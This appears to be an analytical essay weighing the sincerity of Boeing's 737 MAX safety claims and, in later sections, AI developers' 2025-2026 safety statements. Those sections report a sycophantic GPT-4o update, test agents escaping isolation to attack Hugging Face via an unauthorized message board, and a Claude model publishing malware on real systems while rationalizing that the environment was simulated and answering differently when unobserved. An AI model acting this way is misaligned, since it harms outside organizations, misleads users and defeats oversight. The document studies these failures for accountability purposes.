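On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. In the bulletin, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing warned that a bad reading could tilt the stabilizer nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time, and that the movement could start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Pilots could stop it with the two cutout switches. Boeing had accurately described a faulty MCAS but did not mention the system. Publicly, Boeing said it was directing airlines to existing procedures, according to World Airline News' *Boeing statement on MAX 8 Operations Manual Bulletin* (2018).

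Boeing also listed the disagree alert among the signs of trouble, but only "if the AOA indicator option is installed". This condition was Boeing's first hint to most airlines that the alert did not work on their aircraft.

The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day that also left out MCAS. FAA engineers had mentioned it in a draft, but the agency removed it. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, explained that a name missing from every pilot's manual could have confused a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, countered before the committee that pilots could not properly understand a system nobody had described to them, and that its failure did not look like an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The FAA's reason may have been honest, but the name was unfamiliar only because Boeing had asked to leave it out of the manuals and the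 FAA had agreed.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information.

On 27 November Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official called MCAS "just a little bit of software". He said a single failure could not defeat it because a trained pilot was part of the system. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The Boeing officials said they were working on changes, such as letting MCAS activate only once, and expected to finish in about six weeks. One said the only thing worse than the crash would be another one.

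The committee could not tell whether these officials knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation. If they did not know, they may have been describing the system as they understood it.

### "As safe as any airplane"

Boeing made its strongest public safety claim on the day Indonesian investigators published their first findings, according to CAPA's *Boeing releases statement on Lion Air Flight 610 preliminary report* (2018). It assured passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", in a statement reproduced in World Airline News' *Boeing statement on Lion Air flight 610 preliminary report* (2018). Boeing also went through the investigators' account of the crashed aircraft's maintenance problems in detail, which FlightGlobal called unusual.

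The pilots' union had heard about the planned changes to MCAS, but Boeing did not tell the public. The SEC later found that Boeing had already concluded in a safety review that MCAS posed a continuing safety problem, and had begun to redesign it. The SEC also found that Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, had edited and approved the statement.

Muilenburg could have believed that the MAX was safe enough to fly, since Boeing had now told every airline how to stop a false activation. But he approved the much stronger claim that no airliner in history was safer, and it is hard to see what evidence he could have had for it. One of about 240 MAX aircraft had crashed within 17 months of the model's first commercial flight, and Boeing was changing the software involved.

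### How the FAA forecast 15 more crashes

Six days later, on 3 December, the FAA completed its own risk estimate. FlightGlobal reports that FAA analysts assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over the life of the programme, and that 1 per cent of crews would fail to follow the emergency directive successfully. They also allowed for five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board. They concluded that, even with the directive in force, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths unless MCAS was fixed.

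The House committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years, which means one crash every two years. Good Morning America puts it at about 45 years, which means one crash every three years. Even the lower rate would have made the MAX one of the most accident-prone airliners in decades, according to a Dow Jones report reposted in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019).

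Fifteen crashes at a failure rate of 1 per cent imply about 1,500 false activations. Spread over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, that is roughly one a year for every 100 aircraft. The fleet grew from about 240 to 387 aircraft between the two crashes, so at this rate it should have had about one false activation in that time, and it had one.

The assumption about pilots was much weaker. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to react successfully within ten seconds. Boeing's test pilot had failed to do so, but there is no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about him. Two crews had faced the fault in service, and one had crashed. The FAA was relying on its directive to make later crews far more successful.

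The forecast changes a great deal with this one number. These are rough calculations from the FAA's figures, not the agency's own:

| Share of crews that fail | Fatal crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a second crash within the 19 weeks after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 45% |

The first row helps to explain why the FAA let the MAX fly. The agency expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019, so its analysts did not expect the future they described to happen. If they were right about the pilots, the risk in the meantime was small. Dickson later defended the decision by saying that the agency had thought its directive sufficient, according to Aerospace America. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that the FAA had "rolled the dice" (Los Angeles Times, *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing 737 Max crashes without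 a fix*, 2019). The FAA did take a gamble, and it based its estimate of the risk on a guess about pilots that the only two crews to face the fault gave it little reason to trust.

The forecast is weaker evidence of what the FAA's leaders believed. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he did not know the forecast's details, and the FAA refused to tell the committee who else had seen it. In February 2019 FAA officials, including Bahrami, described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". Dickson, who was not in charge at the time, testified that the FAA had not known the root cause. He later wrote that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and that it had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive.

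The forecast also came too late to have influenced the people who approved Boeing's statement of 27 November.

### The weeks before the second crash

On 17 December Boeing gave the FAA a review of how it had developed MCAS. Boeing admitted that it had not repeated its failure analysis after making the system stronger, but concluded that it had broken no rules. The FAA office that supervised Boeing reached the same conclusion in a draft report dated 8 February. Both reviews were about compliance with the regulations. Someone could sincerely believe that Boeing had complied and feel reassured, although compliance did not settle whether a sensor fault could bring down another aircraft.

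On 30 January Boeing proposed that pilots should only have to read about the revised MCAS, the lightest form of training available. Boeing wrote that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the original training material remained valid, and that the system did not affect "flight safety". The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned on 1 March that Boeing was proceeding at its own risk. An FAA official reminded Boeing that it had first described MCAS as operating far outside normal flight.

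This letter looks more like self-deception than lying. A second crash would cost Boeing far more than simulator sessions, so anyone who expected one had good reason to ask for more training. But Boeing had reached its conclusion when MCAS was much weaker, and kept it after redesigning the system and after 189 people died in the first crash.

Ed Pierson, the retired factory supervisor who had warned the 737's general manager in 2018, wrote to Muilenburg in December, spoke to a company lawyer in January and wrote to every member of the board on 19 February. He says that no director replied. His warnings were about exhausted workers and poor quality at the plant, not MCAS. The committee found no evidence that these problems had contributed to either crash, but the directors could not have ruled out a link without looking into his warnings.

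Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Two days later, after China, Britain and many other countries had grounded the MAX, the FAA said its data showed "no systemic performance issues". On 13 March Boeing staff showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. They told him that wreckage indicated the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS operates. By his account, he went straight to the acting head of the FAA and told him, "we need to ground the fleet." The FAA did so that afternoon.

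If this account is accurate, Bahrami probably believed what the agency said. But the FAA waited for proof that the MAX was dangerous, much as Marshall's managers wanted proof that cold O-rings would fail.

Airlines had already stopped carrying passengers on the MAX when Ethiopian investigators published their first report. In a statement Boeing published after the report, Muilenburg said the company remained confident in the aircraft's "fundamental safety" and that new software would prevent any more accidents involving MCAS. He added that the families and friends of Boeing's own employees flew on the aircraft.

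### "Culture of concealment"

In September 2020, the committee's Democratic staff published a report accusing Boeing of a "culture of concealment", citing its silence about the test pilot's slow response and about MCAS itself. They thought the concealment continued after the first crash, when Boeing left MCAS out of its bulletin and mentioned the faulty alert only in passing.

The committee's senior Republicans called the report partisan and argued that Congress should instead act on the recommendations of expert reviews. Their criticism is a fair reason to read the verdict carefully, but it does not affect the emails and minutes quoted in the report. A better objection is that the staff grouped together omissions by different people with different motives. Employees had played down MCAS in 2013 to save on training, while the officials at the union meeting may not have known about the slow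 test. In December 2018 Boeing had also shown the FAA several gaps in its own analysis.

Several groups at Boeing seem to have shared a habit of treating a regulator's questions as an expense. "Culture" is still a reasonable word for that habit. People who had it could also have sincerely believed that the MAX was safe.

### Two pilots and one trial

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. The charge covers conspiring to obstruct a government agency's work by deceit, whether or not anyone loses money. Here the agency was the FAA, whose Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors promised to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the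 agreement.

Prosecutors also accepted that the misconduct was not pervasive at Boeing and that senior managers had not facilitated it. House staff had published nearly the opposite view four months earlier. Neither description came from a trial, and Boeing had helped negotiate the prosecutors' milder one.

Boeing's admission covers only what the two men told the FAA, and they could have deceived the agency while sincerely believing that the MAX was safe.

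Mark Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX. They accused him of defrauding the airlines that bought it. They relied on much the same evidence, including the messages in which he wrote that he had unknowingly misled regulators. His lawyers portrayed him as a scapegoat whose colleagues had not told him about the redesign. In March 2022 a jury in Texas took less than two hours to acquit him on four counts of wire fraud.

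Jurors do not explain their verdicts, and those who acquitted Forkner may have doubted that he understood the redesign, that he meant to cheat the airlines, or that his omission had cost them anything. The acquittal does not show that he told the FAA everything it needed to know. Boeing's admission proves little about him either, since he had no part in the agreement, just as BP's guilty plea proved little about David Rainey.

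Judge Reed O'Connor, who oversaw both cases, ruled in October 2022 that the people killed in the crashes were legally victims of Boeing's conspiracy. He reasoned that the FAA would have required better training if Boeing's pilots had told it the truth, and that trained crews could have saved the aircraft. He did not find that anyone at Boeing had foreseen that the deception would have these effects.

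### The SEC's case against Muilenburg

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Muilenburg $1 million, to settle the SEC's claim that they had misled investors. The SEC objected to the November 2018 statement and to Muilenburg's April 2019 remarks to analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the certification process. According to the SEC, he already knew of information that cast doubt on this.

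The SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had been negligent, so it did not have to show that either had meant to deceive anyone. Both settled without admitting or denying its findings. A headline that accompanied Diario Libre's *Jurado de EE. UU. concede 29 millones de dólares a una familia* (2026) described the case more broadly, as Boeing paying $200 million for claiming that the MAX was safe.

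The SEC's orders are still the best evidence in any of the MAX cases of what an executive knew, because they set out what Muilenburg had been told before he spoke. If the SEC was right, he knew that Boeing was redesigning MCAS for safety reasons, and he approved an assurance that left this out. Passengers deciding whether to fly on the MAX would have wanted to know about the redesign. He may have withheld it because he was confident that pilots could manage until the fix arrived and thought the news would cause needless alarm.

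### How the criminal case ended

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge.

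O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to the terms for choosing an independent monitor, including a reference to diversity, and to the small role they gave the court. In May 2025 the Justice Department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest. Relatives of the victims asked the Fifth Circuit appeals court to intervene, and it refused in March 2026 and again in May.

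None of these decisions depended on whether anyone at Boeing had believed the MAX was safe. Even the guilty plea, which would have given Boeing a criminal conviction, would have rested on the facts about two technical pilots that Boeing had admitted in 2021. The public would have learned nothing new about Boeing's executives from it.

The 2025 agreement also created a $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 people killed, and payments were about to begin in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

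### Civil liability without a finding about knowledge

In 2021 Boeing accepted legal responsibility for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, and admitted that it had built an aircraft with an unsafe condition that helped to cause the crash. The admission does not show what Boeing's staff believed, because a manufacturer can be liable for an unsafe product even if everyone who worked on it thought it was safe. The staff's state of mind would have mattered in a claim for punitive damages, but the families gave up those claims.

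Boeing settled almost all the lawsuits privately. Juries have decided only how much to award a few families of people killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. According to Blick's *Crash d'Ethiopian, Boeing condamné à 29 millions de dollars*, juries awarded $28.45 million to a victim's widower in November 2025, $49.5 million to the family of 24-year-old Samya Stumo in May 2026, and $29 million in August to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer with the UN's World Food Programme. Boeing's lawyer told the Stumo jury that the two sides disagreed only about the amount.

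Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* had called the August trial the "most evidence-packed" so far, but that jury, too, was there to decide damages. Two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash remained after the trial. The last lawsuit over the Lion Air crash had been settled in February.

Shareholders came closer to asking what Boeing's directors had known. They sued the board in Delaware, where directors can be liable for bad faith if they fail to set up a reasonable system for learning about serious risks. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no way for employees' safety complaints to reach it, and no regular discussion of safety until after the second crash. In 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn let the case go ahead. The directors' insurers then settled it for $237.5 million, according to Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros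 aos tribunais* (2026).

Zurn had to assume the allegations were true when deciding whether the case could proceed, so nobody proved them. If they were accurate, the directors may have sincerely believed the MAX was safe, because they had arranged to hear very little about it. That belief does not excuse them under Delaware law. In August 2026 Zurn dismissed a similar case over the Alaska Airlines panel, and Exame attributes the different result to what the board had done and recorded beforehand.

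Some customers and investors have sued Boeing over its safety claims. In September 2026 Boeing asked a judge to rule against subsidiaries of Norwegian Air before trial, arguing that they had no evidence that it misled them about the MAX's safety (Konnath 2026, *Boeing Pushes For Pretrial Win In Norwegian Air 737 Max Suit*). In October another judge dismissed an investment fund's claim because the fund had never bought Boeing shares (Price 2026, *Boeing Beats Investment Fund's 737 Max Fraud Suit For Good*). ch-aviation's *Boeing vs Timaero B737 MAX dispute heads to trial in 2027* reports that a jury in Seattle will hear a claim by the aircraft lessor Timaero from 29 March 2027.

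## 2025–2026: AI developers' safety statements set against the record

The House committee's report on the 737 MAX includes messages that Boeing employees wrote to one another before the crashes. There is much less evidence about AI developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), most public information about the technology's risks has come from the companies themselves, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police their own safety. When a developer's safety claim turns out to be wrong, the same company usually investigates the failure and decides what to publish.

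### What developers assert

The most familiar safety statement is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes one for each big launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks behind a release. Staff ran automated tests, experienced testers used the model, and a small share of users tried it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress, so a model could pass the safety evaluations without being shown to be truthful.

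In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about what it would do as its models became more dangerous. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Since February 2026 it has also provided for Risk Reports, with rules for outside review and redactions, according to the contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

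Some documents also rate the remaining risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models could act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

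Anthropic's rating of "very low" is hard to check because it isn't a number, whereas investigators could compare NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 with the shuttle's record. The rating also covered only catastrophes, and only models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, so none of the incidents of 2026 contradicts it.

Each statement below gets a grade of sincere, withheld (the speakers kept back something listeners needed) or undetermined (the public evidence fits either).

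### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI calls this sycophancy, and its published guidelines for its models' behaviour explicitly discouraged it. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

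OpenAI expected the update to make only a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. The safety claim was mostly implicit in the decision to release, which meant that managers had judged the model good enough. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and none of the launch tests measured it.

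The managers chose the numbers over the testers' impressions. But a model that flatters people should do well in a trial that measures whether people like it. OpenAI should therefore have expected a good result whether or not the update had this fault, so the result did not rebut the testers' impressions. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said can favour agreeable replies. The same preference had therefore influenced both the training and the test.

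By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The software developer Simon Willison found its first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer one of 2 May to a good report on a technical outage (Willison 2025). OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" there and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if they were hard to measure and the user trials looked good.

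This looks like a sincere mistake. OpenAI had little to gain from a model that it would have to withdraw within days, and it published details that made its own process look weak. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own review, and "slightly off" may understate the testers' warning. OpenAI's managers may also have found it easier to trust the results that let them go ahead, as Marshall's managers did when Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern.

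### OpenAI's isolated agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that carry out a task step by step without a person directing them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and it relied on isolating each agent in a virtual computer with no internet access.

The isolation had failed. Some 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

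OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for almost two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some of them. The company's technical report of the same day, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes, describes others.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the board existed |
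| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service | The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let testing resume |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and investigating |

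The leaders who let testing resume were probably sincere. They knew agents had gone further than they should have, but they had fixed the fault they knew about and apparently thought that was enough. OpenAI also seems not to have known about the attack while it was happening. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked. A company hiding an attack would be unlikely to ask the victim for this help.

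It's harder to say what the others believed. On-call staff traced the alert to the message board in June, so some people at OpenAI knew of the board eight days before the July incident, while their leaders did not. The team that saw it in May may have thought it unimportant or assumed someone else was dealing with it. Axios quotes OpenAI as admitting that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The grade for these employees is undetermined. As with Boisjoly's memos, a fair judgement would depend on how many similar alerts had come to nothing.

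Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this part of the account. OpenAI asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the METR statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and took no payment from OpenAI.

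Greenblatt, who took part in the review, writes that the reviewers' agreement excluded assessing how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it cannot show what staff knew in May and June.

In August the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. These inquiries could uncover any messages OpenAI's employees wrote about the June alert at the time, which would be better evidence than the company's later report.

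### Anthropic's isolated agents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. A week later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems in three incidents across 141,006 test runs. The instructions for each test had stated that there was no internet access, but there was. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had known this until the previous week.

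Anthropic's conduct supports its claim. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the search began, found the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organizations on the 27th. But it had little basis for its earlier confidence, since it acknowledged that it could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and that both companies could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Its belief was sincere but careless, like that of the inspector who copied her entries from the last certificate.

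The statement is less clear about Irregular's position. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in one place and a misconfiguration that neither knew about in another. If there was a misunderstanding, someone at Irregular may have thought internet access was allowed. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. On 2 September Casar (2026) complained that its reply had not addressed the question. He also pointed out that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic would have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

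Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. About a week after his letter, Anthropic reported a fourth, from January 2026. Its July search had missed some transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic had replied on 24 August to Casar's first letter. Its account dates the discovery of the missed transcripts only to that month, so it is unclear whether the company already knew about the fourth incident when it replied. If it did, it withheld the answer from a member of Congress who had asked for it; otherwise, it may have left the question open because it was still searching.

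### What Anthropic said its models believed

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. It reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it, "arguably reasonably". In September it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

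Investigators of Challenger and Deepwater Horizon had the same problem with witnesses, but Anthropic could test its account in a way they could not, by rerunning the models from chosen points in the incidents with different evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, while repeatedly writing that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

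Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original model to read the results as signs of a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Its written reasons were a poor guide to what would make it stop, whether or not a model has beliefs in the sense that Mulloy did.

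Anthropic called the pattern biased reasoning. About a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it had used the psychologists' term "motivated reasoning".

The reruns also weakened one reason that Anthropic's July statement gave for "cautious optimism". A newer model had stopped its attack when it recognized that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it kept attacking. Anthropic had treated one fortunate result as evidence of good behaviour, much as people in the near-miss experiments credited a manager whose project had survived by luck.

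Anthropic's July explanation was probably sincere but too confident. Anthropic says that it was in a hurry to disclose the incidents. Motivated reasoning may also have played a part, since the explanation was convenient for Anthropic. It could contrast its own case, in which the connection was open, with that of OpenAI, whose agents had broken out. Concealment is unlikely, because the July statement included the most damaging detail, that Mythos 5 had written early in the run that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and had then talked itself out of the concern. Anthropic also withdrew its explanation within six weeks.

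The incidents affect how far readers can rely on a system card. Anthropic said the behaviour was more severe than anything in its system cards and that its checks before release had given no warning of it. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic did have transcripts of real attacks from January and April, but nobody had recognized them as real attacks. As far as anyone can tell, the system cards left them out because of poor checking, not because Anthropic chose to hide them.

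### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this commitment. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said the company had learned about its benefits and shortcomings.

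Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports its argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that stopped alone would fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety. Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the new policy allowed flexible responses instead of tying the company "to the mast". GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

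According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post defending the change, concedes that people could easily have thought the old policy bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter replied that employees had explicitly told him more than a dozen times that it did, had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises, and had said he should hold the company to it.

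Those employees were probably sincere, since people who expect to break a promise don't usually ask others to hold them to it. It is unclear whether the leaders were sincere too. By February 2026 they no longer intended to pause alone, but the announcement does not show when they changed their minds. If they did so a year earlier, while their staff were still describing the pledge as binding, they withheld this from outsiders who were relying on the pledge. If they did so shortly before the announcement, they disclosed the decision promptly.

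Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, so competition is a weak excuse for abandoning it. But a company could reasonably have expected in 2023 that governments would soon impose similar rules on everyone, and changed its view when they didn't.

The pledge was more useful than Tony Hayward's promise to focus on safety at BP, because it named a condition under which Anthropic would have to stop. Outsiders could therefore see when Anthropic withdrew the pledge. They could not easily tell whether the condition was close to being met, because Anthropic itself measured both its models' capabilities and its safeguards.

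### Pauses after the incidents

In other cases, developers held back to their own disadvantage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, paused some training for two weeks and delayed its Astra model. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, paused the kinds of training it considered riskier. Some of that training was still on hold at the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

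A pause is harder to fake than a statement because it delays products. But both companies had reasons to look careful by then, with lawmakers and state prosecutors asking questions. The best evidence of sincerity is Anthropic's decision to stop its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, a week before it told the public what it had found. It had just discovered signs that the tests were unsafe, and few outsiders would have noticed if it had carried on, so its stated concern at that moment was almost certainly sincere.

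These decisions show that staff took the danger seriously once they had seen it. They are little evidence of what the same people thought in May or June, when OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet and the tests continued.

### What outside reviewers could see

METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. It had already documented dozens across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. How much an outside review adds depends on its terms, which varied widely in autumn 2026.

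On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined what Anthropic's August Risk Report said about misaligned models. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or vetoed it, but it made no cuts, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about the edits, but a review based on one company document can show only whether the document's argument holds together, not whether the company left something out.

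METR had much more access when it examined whether Anthropic's models were speeding up AI research. It saw a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data, and interviewed staff. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for this risk.

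Anthropic's low rating is the best supported of the statements considered here, because people outside the company reached the same conclusion from non-public evidence. The rating is sincere, but it is undetermined whether the company's position on the threshold is too. The evidence was ambiguous, so the disagreement may be honest, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had some reason to prefer the less alarming interpretation.

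Readers cannot check either conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but also defended them on commercial grounds, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat.

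Anthropic withheld this evidence, which readers needed to judge the rating, but it did so openly. METR's researchers had read the evidence, and METR could say that it had been cut and list many of the subjects. Pilots of the 737 MAX had no such warning, because Boeing's manual described the disagree alert without mentioning that it did not work on most of the aircraft. Anthropic's reason may also be a good one, since publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But a company hiding an embarrassing result could give the same reason, and only the reviewers can tell the difference.

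Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for other work. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees would have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions such as customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is also investigating the four hacking incidents, separately from its November reports. Under that agreement Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it, so METR can ask them directly whether anyone noticed the network traffic before 23 July.

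## What carries over from the three disasters to AI developers

Writers had been comparing AI developers with NASA for more than two years before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organizations' systems. Most were thinking of Challenger's O-rings. The comparison is strong in some places and weak in others, and the disasters also provide evidence about which precautions would have helped.

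### Departures from what was planned

A former spacecraft test engineer who now helps develop AI risk standards wrote *Reflections on safety*, an essay from early 2024 on the OECD's AI policy website. The engineer recalls Feynman's remark that NASA's safety criteria shifted "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could keep to schedule, and warns that developers who train larger models first and assess the danger afterwards are also making safety a secondary priority.

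Feynman's criticism depended on a written expectation, since Thiokol's design allowed no hot gas to touch an O-ring. Developers train a language model rather than design it part by part, then test it to find out what it does, and nobody has written down limits for most of its behaviour. If each release flatters users a little more than the last, reviewers who compare it only with the previous release may never notice. Drift is therefore harder to see than it was at NASA, and a manager who missed it could more easily be sincere in claiming that the model is safe.

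The comparison is much closer for the barriers around a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant their agents to have no internet access during the tests, which is as definite a limit as "no erosion" was for the shuttle's O-rings. In May 2026 some of OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet and the testing went on, much as shuttle flights went on after engineers found burned O-rings.

### Many releases and many near misses

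In a December 2025 essay, quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" to AI products. One of his concerns was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and a model that reads them may follow them. He wrote that companies let unreliable output trigger important actions and then drop human checks because nothing went wrong last time. In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

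He is right about the reasoning, and a clean record is even weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle. Attackers choose when to attack, so a year without incidents may mean only that nobody tried. Software companies also lack one of NASA's excuses, because they can attack their own products thousands of times before selling them, while Vaughan accepted that only a flight could put all the real forces on a booster joint.

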